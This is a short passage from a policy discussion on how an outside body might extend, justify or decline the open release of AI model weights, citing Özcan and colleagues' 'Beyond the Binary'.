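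The outside body could also extend the trial when the evidence was unclear, since it could still publish the weights later. But repeated extensions would amount to a refusal, so it would have to explain each one and say what evidence would change its mind. For some models, no evidence may be enough to justify release. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge in *Beyond the Binary* that growing capabilities may eventually make some models unsafe at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.
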